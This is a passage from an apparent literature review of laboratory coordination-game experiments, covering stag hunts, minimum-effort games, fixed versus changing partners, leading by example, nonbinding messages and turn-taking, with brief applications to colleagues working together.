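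The 1998 design may have helped its groups by letting players revise a choice until time ran out and automatically repeating the previous choice of anyone who did nothing. These rules make it easier for high effort to continue after a disappointing round, but they don't explain why the players choosing the lowest efforts were so willing to raise them. Effort also cost more in Copenhagen, at two thirds of the benefit it could bring, compared with half in the experiments by Van Huyck and his colleagues.

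The 2023 experiment deserves more weight because it had 78 groups rather than 18, and it had a very good chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. Gärtner and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Leng and others, in which players could change their effort every 0.3 seconds for a minute at a time. These players coordinated no better than those who made one-off choices, despite having far more opportunities to adjust. Evidently, more time often doesn't help a group coordinate, though it can.

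None of this work on longer horizons used pairs. Extra rounds should help a pair more than a larger group, because a leader needs only one follower, but most fixed pairs didn't need them. Weber's pooled figures imply that 11 of the 14 Texas pairs were already efficient in the fifth round and that only one more became efficient in the last two. A seven-round experiment can't show whether the remaining two pairs would have raised their effort later or stayed where they were.

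Players might lose less by trying a higher effort if they can raise it in smaller steps. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin gave groups of five and seven people 101 possible choices instead of seven, and about twice as many rounds as usual. Devetag and Ortmann report that people tended to try higher choices, and that in some treatments the groups crept steadily toward the efficient outcome. All the groups had both the finer choices and the extra rounds, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Payoffs also didn't depend on the single lowest choice, which made a high effort safer than in the standard game. Goeree and Holt's players could also move in tiny steps, but they moved toward lower effort when effort was expensive.

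### Who plays, and for how much

Some populations may be better at this game. Engelmann and Normann found in 2010 that Danish participants were much more likely than others to reach the efficient equilibrium, even within ten rounds. Gärtner and colleagues ran their experiment in Denmark partly with this in mind, and made effort more expensive so that the game would not be too easy. Danes did start with higher efforts than the other participants, but the groups of four with more Danes in them did not finish with higher efforts.

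The group's average score on a cognitive reflection test, a short set of puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, was the characteristic that best predicted success. People who scored well made higher first choices, but they were no more likely than others to keep choosing above the minimum afterwards. People who said they trusted others were more likely to do so. These are correlations from one experiment with groups of four, but they fit the idea that starting well and recovering from a bad start depend on different traits.

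The stakes in most of these experiments were low. A Texas student whose pair played 7 in all seven rounds earned $9.10, compared with $4.90 for a pair that always played 1. Low stakes could make people careless or more willing to take a chance on a partner. Gärtner and colleagues tested this by multiplying the payoffs by five, from a maximum of about 16 cents a round to about 81 cents. Four of 36 groups were efficient with the low stakes and three of 42 with the high ones. People changed their choices more often when less was at stake, but this didn't lead to better outcomes. Even the higher stakes were small, and a pair with a job or a large project at risk might well be more cautious.

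Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They argue that most of what helps in experiments, such as talking and seeing what others do, is common in ordinary life. That is a fair point about groups that learn only their lowest number, but participants in experiments also know the payoffs exactly, which people in ordinary life usually don't. Every participant in the Texas and Chicago experiments had a printed table of the payoffs and knew that their partner had the same one, so a pair stuck at 1 could see exactly what it was missing. Two colleagues who have always rushed their report may never have seen a careful one, and may not agree on how much better it would be.

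## Stag hunt experiments: how risk and a fixed partner change the outcome

The fixed pairs in Texas and Chicago played a game in which aiming for the best outcome was only moderately risky. Stag hunt experiments help separate the effect of risk from the effect of keeping the same partner. Some use much riskier games, such as the one with payoffs of 1,000 and 800, and some compare fixed partners with changing ones.

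### Most people end up playing safe with changing partners

Cooper and colleagues had people play the 1,000/800 game for 22 rounds with changing partners. Silva reanalysed the data in *Coordination in stag hunt games* (2024) and found that 57% of first-round choices were risky. That share fell to 27% a quarter of the way through, 7% halfway through and 3% in the last round.

Best-response adjustment predicts this decline. When 57% of people choose the risky action, it earns 570 on average, while the safe action earns 800 for certain. People who try the risky action therefore soon have a reason to stop, and as more of them stop, its average payoff falls further.

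*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports the same result with the same game and some variations on it. The 100 participants played ten rounds and never met the same partner twice. Risky choices fell from 43% in the first round to 10% in the last.

### Equal basins, unequal stakes

The basin of attraction depends only on the ratio of the losses from the two kinds of mismatch, so doubling both losses doesn't change it. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck tested whether behaviour also stays the same. Each of 24 groups of eight people played one of three games for 75 rounds with randomly drawn partners. In all three games, each player earned 45 if both chose risky, and a player who chose risky alone earned 0.

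| Payoff if both play safe | Loss from safe against risky | Loss from risky against safe | Risky choices in round eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 12 | 71% |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 55% |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | 31% |

The basin is 0.2 in each game, yet people chose the risky action much less often where mistakes led to larger losses. (The shares come from the data that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, and the 71% includes eight later groups that played an equivalent game.) Devetag and Ortmann report that play also converged faster when mistakes led to larger losses. This makes sense if people respond noisily to payoffs. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either action expects to lose 4.5 by choosing the risky one in the first game and 15 in the last, and people notice a large loss sooner than a small one.

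But the games also differ in how much a pair gains by coordinating on the efficient equilibrium. Moving from joint safe play to joint risky play raises each player's payoff from 12 to 45 in the first game, but only from 40 to 45 in the last. People may have kept trying to reach the efficient equilibrium in the first game because they had more to gain.

Kendall ran an experiment in 2022 that separates the two explanations. As Silva describes it, 128 people played one of two games for 75 rounds with changing partners. Both games had the same two losses, 11 and 13 points, so the basin was about 0.46 in each. The efficient equilibrium paid each player 1 point more than the safe one in the first game and 71 points more in the second. Risky choices fell from 64% to 50% in the first game and rose from 81% to 88% in the second. The size of this gain apparently affects people's choices, though best-response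 theories and risk dominance both leave it out.

But groups varied a lot around these averages. Four groups played the game with little to gain. By the last round, everyone in one group was choosing risky and almost everyone in another was choosing safe, while the other two groups were about evenly split.

### Eight experiments pooled

Dal Bó and colleagues combined data from eight earlier experiments, including those of Cooper, Clark and Battalio and their colleagues. The data cover 970 people in 90 sessions and 18 treatments. They compared the first round with the eighth, the last round that every experiment reached. They left out every treatment in which people kept the same partner throughout, so their analysis can't show directly what lasting pairs do.

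People chose risky more often when its basin was larger, and this relationship strengthened with experience. In round eight, the estimated share of risky choices was about 18 percentage points higher for each 0.1 increase in the basin, controlling for whether risky was risk dominant. In round one, the estimate was only 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The cost of effort in Goeree and Holt's minimum-effort game also began to matter only after the first round, so people in both games seem to learn about risk mostly from experience.

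But the basin left much of the variation unexplained. In the two treatments with a basin of two thirds, at least 96% of people chose risky in round eight. In treatments with basins between 0.1 and 0.5, the share ranged from 0% to 90%. Results also differed widely between groups playing equivalent games. In eight sessions that used a game with a basin of 0.25, nobody chose risky in round eight of one session, while everybody did in another.

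The pooled data also contain little evidence about games in which the efficient action is fairly safe, because nearly three quarters of the treatments had basins between 0.2 and one third.

Some of the variation seems to come from how often two people could expect to meet. Among the treatments with a basin of 0.2, Dal Bó and colleagues found more risky play where the same two people would meet more often. In the 1,000/800 game, where any two people met once or twice, 13% of choices were risky in round eight. In Battalio's game with the largest losses, where any two people met about eleven times in total, the share was 31%, even though that game offered relatively less to gain. By round eight, Battalio's participants had met each partner only about once, so they can't have learned much about particular people. If meetings explain the difference, it must be because people expected to meet more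 often, or because they had many more rounds in which to benefit from early risky choices.

But those expectations didn't sustain efficient play. Across Battalio's three games, the average share of risky choices fell from 63% in the first round to 35% a quarter of the way through and 24% by the end.

Silva extended the pooled data to ten experiments with 182 sessions and more than 2,500 people, again without fixed partners. In these games, risk dominance favours the safe action or is neutral. On average, the share of risky choices fell from 61% at the start of a session to 37% at the end. But in 18% of sessions, at least four out of five people chose the risky action in the last round.

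To explain the differences between games, Silva proposes a measure that combines the appeal of the efficient payoff with the risk of aiming for it. First rescale the payoffs so that joint risky play pays 1 and a lone risky choice pays 0. Let *a* be the payoff when both play safe and *b* the payoff for playing safe against a risky partner. The measure, called relative salience, is then

[exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(*a*))] ÷ [exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(1 − *b*))]

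The first bracket compares the payoffs of the two equilibria. The second compares the loss from playing risky against a safe partner (*a*) with the loss from playing safe against a risky one (1 − *b*). In the 1,000/800 game, the result is 0.55 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.85. In Kendall's two games, the results are 0.97 and 1.38.

In most games that score below 1, most people end up choosing safe. But on average, a majority keeps choosing risky only when the score is above about 1.15, so an efficient outcome apparently needs a clear advantage. When the score is within 5% of 1, it doesn't reliably predict what people will do. Silva tested the formula on existing experiments, and it still needs testing on new ones.

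### Sixteen games at once

Dal Bó and colleagues also ran a new experiment to fill the gap in the range of basins. Seventy students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts side by side on one screen for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In every game, players earned 90 points each if both made the risky choice and 60 each if both made the safe choice, while the payoffs for mismatched choices varied between games. The table gives the results for seven of the 16 games.

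| Safe against risky | Risky against safe | Basin | Risky in round 1 | Risky in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.77 | 84% | 97% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.56 | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.38 | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |

The risky action was risk dominant in eight of the 16 games, and by the last round a majority chose it in seven of those eight and in none of the others. Risk dominance therefore predicts the majority choice rather well, but it predicts the size of the majority and the behavior of a given group less well. In the game with a basin of 0.57, more than 90% of participants in one session came to choose the risky action, while fewer than 20% did in another.

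The size of the efficient action's basin of attraction mattered much more in games where that action was risk dominant. When the basin was smaller than one half, making the efficient action somewhat less risky had little effect.

This may be partly because people saw 16 games at once. When other students played only one game per round, they chose the risky action considerably more often. In the game with a basin of 0.38, their share of risky choices rose with experience to a high level, although they too had a new partner every round. It isn't clear why, but the number of options is probably not the reason, since giving people five actions instead of two made little difference. In the 16-game version, people's first choices in a game also depended on how risky the neighbouring games on the screen were.

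### Dislike of risk is not the main cause

If people play safe because they dislike gambling in general, changing how they are paid should change what they do. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this by having another 70 students play the same 16 games for lottery tickets. A student who earned 80 points had an 80% chance of winning $35 and otherwise got nothing from the game. Students should want the best chance of winning the prize however they feel about risk, so ordinary risk aversion no longer gives them a reason to play safe.

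In the first round, students paid in lottery tickets behaved noticeably differently from those paid in the usual way in only three of the 16 games, and by the last round there were no significant differences. Cooper and colleagues had also paid people in lottery tickets, and nearly all of their participants ended up playing safe. These results suggest that doubt about the partner matters more than dislike of gambling, although the procedure relies on people treating probabilities consistently, which they don't always do.

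### Keeping the same partner

In an experiment published in 2001, Clark and Sefton directly compared play with fixed and changing partners. According to Devetag and Ortmann, 60% of first-round choices were risky when people knew they would keep the same partner, compared with 30% when they knew partners would change. Nobody had yet seen anyone else's choices, so the difference must come from what people expected or hoped to achieve in later rounds, perhaps by leading their partner to the better equilibrium.

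If people chose independently, these percentages imply that both partners chose risky in 36% of the fixed pairs and only 9% of the changing ones. They also imply that 48% of the fixed pairs began with a mismatch, so the outcome for many of them depended on the later rounds. In those rounds, fixed pairs had fewer mismatches than changing pairs and chose risky more often.

People don't always need a fixed partner to choose the efficient but risky action. In *Playing safe in coordination games*, Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues (2003) used four stag hunts with basins of 0.25 or 0.5, and more than half of all choices were the risky action with both fixed and changing partners. People changed their choices when the efficient action became riskier, but not when the efficient equilibrium became more attractive relative to the safe one. That conflicts with Kendall's results, though the amount a pair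 could gain differed far more between Kendall's two games. Devetag and Ortmann count this experiment among those in which fixed matching made play more efficient.

*Patience and coordination in the repeated stag hunt* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2011) provides the most detailed evidence on fixed pairs. Students at George Mason University played ten rounds with one partner, and the analysis covers the choices of 167 of them. The share of risky choices rose sharply in the second round, and about 64% of choices were risky over the whole game. So these pairs didn't show the steady decline in risky choices that is common when partners change.

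Pairs tended to repeat their success or failure from one round to the next. Of the pairs in which both partners chose risky, 93% did so again in the next round, while 88% of the pairs that failed to do so failed again. When only one partner chose risky, that person chose it again 51% of the time.

The experiment's design made it hard for one player to lead the other to the risky choice. After each round, players learned only their own earnings, and the safe choice earned the same amount whatever the partner did. A player who chose safe therefore couldn't tell whether the partner had taken a risk. A player who took the risk alone learned that the partner had played safe, but could only keep trying and hope that the partner would try too. Fixed pairs who see each other's choices would probably do better.

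#### Which pairs succeed

After the game, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues measured the students' patience with 20 choices between $10 the next day and a larger amount a week later. They also tested the students' reasoning with visual puzzles and measured their attitudes to risk with choices between lotteries.

Pairs did better when both partners were more patient. If each partner's patience was one standard deviation higher, the chance that both chose the risky option in a given round was 15 percentage points higher, and the two together earned $1.20 more over the ten rounds. Reasoning ability and attitudes to risk had no detectable effect.

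Patient people differed from less patient people mainly in switching less between the two actions. They chose the risky action only slightly more often, 66% of the time compared with 62%. A partner who keeps choosing risky is easier to coordinate with than one who switches back and forth, even if both choose it equally often. The less patient partner's patience score also predicted a pair's success better than the more patient partner's did, which suggests that one patient partner can't make up for an impatient one.

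These are correlations, and the one with gender was stronger than the one with patience. After controlling for the other measures, pairs of men were about 40 percentage points more likely than pairs of women to end up both choosing the risky option. The researchers had no explanation for this difference.

#### How much a bad start matters

Although 88% of failing pairs failed again, this doesn't prove that failure causes more failure. Some pairs may consist of two cautious people who would have played safe anyway. To separate these explanations, *How large looms the ghost of the past?* (Al-Ubaydli, 2011) randomly assigned groups different histories. A history of inefficient play made the efficient equilibrium harder to reach, but by less than a comparison of groups with naturally good and bad histories would suggest. Part of the apparent effect came from differences in people's attitudes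 to risk.

This conflicts somewhat with the finding that risk attitudes didn't matter in the ten-round game. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that their feedback rule may explain the difference, since only a risky choice revealed what the partner had done. Cautious people would then have had a reason to take the risk early on.

### Games that change from round to round

One experiment with changing partners produced far more efficient play than the others. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had groups of eight people play 75 stag hunts in which the safe payoff changed every round. It could be anything between 0 and 1, on a scale where the risky action pays 1 if both players choose it and 0 if only one does. The experimenters also kept swapping the labels and positions of the two actions, so a player couldn't repeat the last choice that had worked.

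Devetag and Ortmann report the results separately for games with a safe payoff below one half, where the risky choice is risk-dominant, and above one half, where the safe choice is.

| Safe payoff | Risky choices in first ten rounds | Risky choices in last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 85% | almost 100% |
| Above 0.5 | 65% | about 90% |

They suggest that the changing games led people to look for a general principle instead of copying what had worked in the previous round. One simple principle, "choose the action that could give us both the most," applies to every game in the series. Choosing risky was also fairly safe in about half of the games, which helped. When the safe payoff is 0.2, a player needs to be only a little more than 20% confident that the partner will choose risky. After seeing many people choose risky in such games, the player has some reason to expect it when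 the safe payoff is 0.7.

Repeated meetings can't explain the difference by themselves. Devetag and Ortmann also note that participants knew they would stay with the same seven people and meet each of them about ten times. But Battalio's participants met each other just as often over 75 rounds of an unchanging game, and their risky choices fell to 24%.

Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, repeated the experiment with twelve groups of eight. They counted a group as having settled on a principle if at least 80% of its choices in the last 15 rounds followed that principle. Eight groups settled on the efficient action, and none settled on the safe action or the risk dominant one. In four of those eight groups, every choice in the last 15 rounds was efficient.

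However, people in these groups had little to learn. Averaged over the twelve groups, 85% of choices were efficient in the first 15 rounds and 88% in the last 15. The changing games seem to have helped mainly by getting people to start well and preventing the usual decline.

Slight uncertainty about the payoffs doesn't seem to undo this effect. Economists later gave some groups noisy private estimates of a changing safe payoff, the situation from which van Damme and Carlsson derive risk dominance. Their play still came close to payoff dominance, much like that of groups that saw the exact payoff. Each person's payoff was an average over matches with all seven others, so one cautious partner lowered it less than in an ordinary stag hunt.

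Changing a single payoff can change how people play. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, had groups of ten people play about 30 rounds of either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, then switched them to the other game, which differed in only one payoff. Groups that had played inefficiently in the prisoner's dilemma usually played more efficiently in the stag hunt, but efficient play in the stag hunt never carried over to the prisoner's dilemma.

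### What this means for a lasting partnership

Experiments in which people meet once or twice are most informative about how strangers begin. Even then, they probably make people look too cautious, because Clark and Sefton's participants were twice as likely to start with the risky choice when they expected to keep the same partner.

Battalio's participants met repeatedly but couldn't recognise each other. If a player took a risk to encourage someone, they would next meet that person about seven rounds later on average, without knowing it, and the other person wouldn't know whom to reward. Two colleagues don't have this problem, so the decline in those groups is weak evidence that colleagues would fail in the same way.

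The experiments with fixed pairs come closest to a real partnership, but they last only ten rounds. In the George Mason data, 12% of failing pairs succeeded in the next round and 7% of successful pairs lapsed. If those rates stayed the same for every pair, roughly 63% of pairs would be playing efficiently at any given time in the long run. The true figure could be lower if some pairs are permanently stuck, or higher if partners can see each other's attempts to lead.

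Partners outside the laboratory also rarely face the same task every time. A monthly report may be easy in March and difficult in April, and an easy one lets each partner find out, at little risk, whether the other will do careful work. Rankin and colleagues' results suggest that this variety could help, but their participants changed partners every round. None of these experiments gave fixed pairs a game that changed from round to round.

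## How pairs reach the better outcome: leading by example, talking and shared history

A pair that starts badly can improve only if the partners come to expect something different from each other. In most of the experiments so far they couldn't talk, so one of them had to choose the better action before there was any sign that it would earn more. Economists call this teaching, because the teacher accepts a loss to change what the partner expects. Teaching can't be identified from choices alone, since someone who chooses the risky action in a stag hunt may simply expect the partner to choose it too.

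### Leading by example

Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence*, told the two apart by asking people what they expected their partner to do. In every round, students at New York University chose an action and stated how likely their partner was to choose each available action, with a reward for accurate forecasts. A student counted as a teacher if they repeatedly chose the equilibrium action even though their own forecast implied that another action would earn more.

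Students in 32 pairs played one of two games for 20 rounds, then changed partners and played the other. Each player had three actions. Each game had only one equilibrium in which players don't randomise, so neither was a coordination game. No other outcome was better for both players than this equilibrium, so a player trying to teach a partner had little reason to doubt which outcome to aim for.

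The researchers counted a pair as converged only if both partners were playing their equilibrium action by the 18th round and never departed from it afterward. By this strict test, 17 of 32 pairs converged in one game and 16 of 32 in the other.

In the pairs that converged, one partner's actions usually changed before their beliefs did. In the first game, the partner who settled first did so in round 3.4 on average, but their forecasts didn't justify that choice until round 7.3. The other partner's choices settled at almost the same time as their forecasts began to justify them, around round 8. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because it selects the first partner for having settled early. But the gap remained when Hyndman and colleagues excluded people who had played the equilibrium action from the start.

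They found a teacher in virtually every pair that converged, which suggests that pairs rarely converge without one. But they also found a teacher in many pairs that didn't converge, and they don't report separate convergence rates for pairs with and without one, so the evidence doesn't show how much a teacher improves a pair's chances.

In one pair that failed, a teacher played her equilibrium action ten rounds in a row, then gave up. Her partner played his in rounds 4, 7 and 8 but kept switching back. He would have earned 37% more by sticking with it from round 4. In a pair that succeeded, the teacher held out for five rounds and gave up in the sixth, the same round in which his partner switched. The teacher noticed and started again, and they converged in round 9. They might have failed too if the timing had been slightly different.

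Hyndman and colleagues blame most failures on partners who changed their expectations too slowly. In the pairs that failed, attempts to teach (runs of at least three equilibrium choices) lasted 5.6 rounds on average. In the pairs that converged with one partner ahead of the other, the second usually followed within three rounds. Many of the failed teachers had therefore waited longer than a quick partner would have needed.

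The researchers measured how quickly people learned by fitting a model in which each round counts γ times as much as the round after it. If γ is 0, only the last round matters, and if γ is 1, all past rounds matter equally. In the two games, γ averaged 0.56 and 0.62 for people who followed a teacher successfully, and 0.85 for people in pairs that failed. The slow learners were no worse at choosing the best response to their forecasts of what their partner would do, but those forecasts were out of date.

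How much a partner's learning speed matters depends on the game. Suppose your partner has played safe for five rounds and then switches to risky for good. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 1,000 and 800, you should choose risky only if you are more than 80% sure that your partner will too. You reach that point after seeing three risky choices if your γ is 0.56, and after eight if it is 0.85. In those eight rounds your partner loses 6,400 compared with playing safe, and needs 32 rounds in which you both choose risky to recover it. If the game required you to be only more than 50% sure, you would need to see two risky choices with the lower γ and three with the higher, so slow learning would hardly matter.

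Other versions of the experiment made teaching less worthwhile. When partners changed every round, the share of equilibrium choices in rounds 11 to 20 was 36% rather than 65% in one game and 7% rather than 55% in the other. Hiding the partner's payoffs also lowered this share. Models in which people only look back at past rounds don't predict these reductions.

Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier experiment by Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann that used true coordination games. Each pair played one of four games for 20 rounds, and every game had an efficient and an inefficient equilibrium. The games differed in how much one of the partners gained from moving to the efficient equilibrium and how much that partner lost by choosing the efficient action alone.

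| Gain from the efficient equilibrium | Loss from leading | Pairs that converged to the efficient equilibrium | Pairs that converged to the inefficient one |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 53% | 18% |
| Low | Low | 42% | 16% |
| High | High | 38% | 25% |
| Low | High | 27% | 40% |

People taught most when teaching cost little and the reward was high, and those pairs did best. They still did much worse than the fixed pairs from Texas in the minimum-effort game, though the teaching study used a stricter test of convergence. Twelve of the 14 Texas pairs were efficient by the seventh round.

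### Saying what you intend to do

Teaching by example means giving up earnings, and in ordinary life one partner would usually just suggest the better outcome. Cooper and colleagues let players send messages in the 1,000/800 stag hunt, with partners who changed every round. Before choosing, one or both players could send a nonbinding message saying what they intended to do. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that pairs reached the efficient outcome in 0% of the last 11 rounds without messages, 53% with a message from one player and 90% with messages from both.

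Messages from both players may have worked better because, when only one player speaks, that player still has to guess whether the other believed the message. But in games where Cooper and colleagues added a cooperative action that was never in a player's own interest, one-way messages increased efficient play, while two-way messages didn't always help.

#### Promises that a player would make anyway

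Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that in some stag hunts, an agreement to play the efficient equilibrium carries no information about what the players will do. Suppose that playing safe earns 900 against a risky partner and 700 against a safe one. A player who intends to play safe wants the partner to take the risk, and so will promise to play risky, just as a player who really intends to play risky would. The partner learns nothing from the promise and should ignore it. In the 1,000/800 game, by contrast, a player who intends to play safe has no reason to lie, because playing safe earns 800 whatever the partner does.

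Joseph Farrell, another economist, replied that the incentive to lie depends on when people choose. If you have already chosen safe, you have a reason to lie. If you haven't chosen yet, and you say you will play risky and expect your partner to believe you, you earn 1,000 by playing risky and 900 by playing safe, so you do best by keeping your word. Both arguments are consistent, and which one applies depends on whether people expect others to believe them.

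Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's argument with students in Manchester, who never played with the same partner twice. Before each choice, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose". In all three games, players earned 1,000 each if both chose the risky option, and a player who chose it alone earned 0.

| Safe against a risky partner | Both safe | Pairs in which both promised to play risky | Of these, pairs in which both did |
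|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 74% | 93% |
| 900 | 700 | 65% | 25% |
| 700 | 900 | 25% | 72% |

In the first game, messages raised the share of pairs reaching the efficient outcome from 2% to 70%. In the second, where Aumann's argument applies, the share rose only from 5.5% to 18.5%, and mismatches rose from 27% of pairs to 47%. Some people evidently believed a promise that their partner then broke.

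In the third game, players have a reason to be honest, because someone who intends to play safe wants the partner to play safe as well. People mostly kept their agreements, but about half of all messages announced the safe action, and most play was safe. Joint safe play paid 900, and Clark and colleagues suspect that the extra 100 from the better outcome wasn't enough to make people try for it. So honest communication can also help partners settle on the inefficient equilibrium.

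#### A written promise

Charness got a very different result with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair wrote "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B" on a slip of paper, and then both players chose an action. B was the efficient action, and all three payoff tables met Aumann's condition. Pairs reached the efficient outcome 86% of the time, compared with 16% when nobody could send a message.

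The amount of trust that B required made little difference. Depending on the payoff table, choosing B made sense only if a player was at least 67%, 83% or 88% sure that the partner would choose it too. The efficient outcome occurred 84%, 88% and 86% of the time, respectively.

Charness also tested Farrell's point by having the sender secretly choose an action before writing the message. The share of efficient outcomes fell to 38%. Two of the six groups played B almost throughout, two soon gave it up, and two remained mixed. Devetag and Ortmann list Charness's paper as evidence for Aumann's argument, but it supports the argument only in the version where the action came first. Charness concluded that the argument failed when the message came first, as it usually does when people make a plan.

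In a prisoner's dilemma with the same procedure, 79% of senders announced the cooperative action, but only about one in ten of them then chose it, so reluctance to break a written promise doesn't by itself explain how the students in Barcelona behaved.

The payoffs don't explain the disagreement with the Manchester results either, because 84% of pairs reached the efficient outcome when Charness used the second Manchester game. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the students and in the form of the messages. In Barcelona one person wrote by hand, while in Manchester both typed at once. Simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret, although they worked very well in the 1,000/800 game.

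All of these people spoke to partners they would soon leave, which should make lying easier. Devetag and Ortmann describe experiments by Duffy and Feltovich in which players could also see their partner's past actions. When promises were credible, messages improved coordination more than seeing past actions did, and the chance of being caught in a lie improved it further. Long-term partners routinely catch each other's lies.

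But talking may matter less for fixed pairs. Camerer and Knez describe an experiment in which a randomly chosen leader urged the others to choose high numbers in the minimum-effort game. Groups of eight to ten failed despite the speech, while pairs succeeded with or without it. Participants still blamed the leaders of the large groups and credited the leaders of the pairs.

### A good shared history

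Once two partners have succeeded together, each has reason to expect the other to do the same again. This expectation can persist when a third person joins. Camerer and Knez took four pairs that had reached effort 7 and added a newcomer to each, after showing the newcomer what the pair had chosen. Everyone then chose 7 in each of the next five rounds. Only one of the seven groups that had started with three people had reached 7.

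Weber extended the idea to groups of twelve by starting with pairs and adding people one at a time, telling each newcomer what had happened before. Groups that grew slowly enough did much better than those that started with twelve members. When participants controlled the growth, they tended to add people too quickly, and efficient play collapsed. They apparently didn't realise how easily this could happen or how hard it would be to undo.

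Good habits can carry over to a different task, but they don't always. Camerer and Knez had pairs play the minimum-effort game for five rounds and then a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, 71% of people chose the most cooperative action, compared with 15% to 30% among pairs who had played only that game. They also expected more cooperation from their partners, so they weren't just repeating a familiar number.

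In both of these games, players chose a number from 1 to 7. When the prisoner's dilemma offered three actions numbered 1 to 3, the effect mostly disappeared. Half of the people with a good history chose the most cooperative action, compared with 29% and 42% in the comparison rounds, and the difference was not statistically significant. The incentives were the same, but players could no longer choose 7. They seem to have carried over the idea of both choosing 7 more than the idea of doing what was best for both of them.

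Duffy and Fehr, whose participants changed partners, found no transfer from the stag hunt to the prisoner's dilemma. Rankin and colleagues kept changing the labels in a series of stag hunts, so participants never had a fixed label to rely on, but they still chose the efficient action. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, every game in that series was a coordination game. A pair that has learned to write careful reports together may therefore need to coordinate again when it starts preparing budgets, unless its work has already varied a good deal.

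### When the partners want different things

So far, both partners have preferred the same equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, each prefers a different one. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, used this version, with the first player's payoff given first:

| | Second player chooses X | Second player chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses X | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses Y | 0, 0 | 3, 9 |

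Matching on X or on Y is an equilibrium, but neither is better for both players. If the partners alternate between the two, each earns an average of 6 a round.

Nine fixed pairs in Hong Kong played this game for 60 rounds without talking, and seven learned to take turns. Most alternated every round, while one pair played one partner's favourite for about 30 rounds and then the other's. The fixed pairs matched 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people who kept changing partners. When a random "X" or "Y" was publicly announced before each round, people with changing partners matched 91% of the time, because they could do whatever the computer announced. The announcement made no significant difference to fixed pairs, who already had a way to coordinate.

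One fixed pair shows how a one-sided arrangement can break down. These two players matched only on the second player's favourite action. They matched just once in the last ten rounds, and in most of their mismatches over the whole game, each chose their own favourite.

People tend to teach the equilibrium that suits them. Terracol and Vaksmann had 17 fixed pairs play a game with three equilibria, two that each favoured one player and a compromise that gave both a middling payoff. Hyndman and colleagues report that three pairs had converged after 20 rounds and nine after 30. Of those nine, four settled on one side's favourite, five on the other's and none on the compromise. Messages can help with such conflicts. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues found in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989) that messages made equilibrium play much more common. One-way messages worked best, presumably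 because two people speaking at once can each announce their own favourite.

A player can teach a partner to take turns. Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, had 192 students play a game about two fishermen who choose between a good spot and a bad one. If both go to the same spot, they split its catch. Each player earns more at the good spot whatever the other does, so in a single round both go there. Over many rounds, they earn more by taking turns at the good spot. The students played seven of these repeated games, each with a new partner and a 90% chance of continuing after every round.

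| | Smaller difference between spots | Larger difference between spots |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff if both choose the good spot | 49 | 60 |
| Average payoff from taking turns | 70 | 70 |
| Loss from giving up the good spot while the partner keeps it | 7 | 40 |

With the smaller difference, a player who offers the first turn loses 7 and can gain 21 a round on average if the partner reciprocates. With the larger one, the player loses 40 to gain 10 a round, so it takes four rounds to recover the loss. Students took turns often in both versions, but they taught and alternated more when the first offer meant a smaller loss.

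Experience reduced this difference. Someone who had already taken turns successfully was more likely to make the first offer to a new partner, and when both partners had such experience, they alternated about as often in both versions. What people give up to teach a partner seems to matter most when they haven't yet seen teaching work.

### Is coordination failure common?

Economists draw opposite conclusions from this literature. Camerer wrote in 2003 that "coordination failure is common." Devetag and Ortmann dispute that claim in their survey. They argue that failure is the exception because they think many features that improve results in the laboratory are common outside it, including small groups, fixed partners, little to lose from experimenting, visible choices, communication and slow growth.

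Large groups that can't talk nearly always fail at the minimum-effort game, while most fixed pairs succeed. Researchers largely accept these results but disagree about whether ordinary situations are more like the large groups or the pairs. Devetag and Ortmann admit that a literature survey can't settle this. Researchers would first have to agree on which features of a situation matter and then measure them outside the lab, which they have hardly begun to do.

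We also can't tell from a list of remedies how often people have them. Many partnerships combine helpful features with harmful ones. Two colleagues writing a report together are fixed partners and can talk, which favours Devetag and Ortmann's view. But if a careful draft takes one of them a weekend and improves the report only slightly, they are more like the pairs of whom 27% reached the efficient equilibrium and 40% settled on the inefficient one. They may also disagree about which report is better, or each may promise to be careful mainly to get the other to be careful.

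The answer also depends on whether a small loss counts as failure. In the third Manchester game, two players who settle on the safe action give up only 10% of what they could earn, and they may reasonably decide that an extra 100 points isn't worth the risk of getting nothing.

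## Experiments in which the partners do not have the same information

In the games so far, both partners could see every payoff and were unsure only about each other. But people who work together often know different things. One colleague may have spoken to the client while the other writes the report, or neither may know how much they would earn by working differently. Assistance games are similar in that only the human knows the shared goal.

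### Inventing a code

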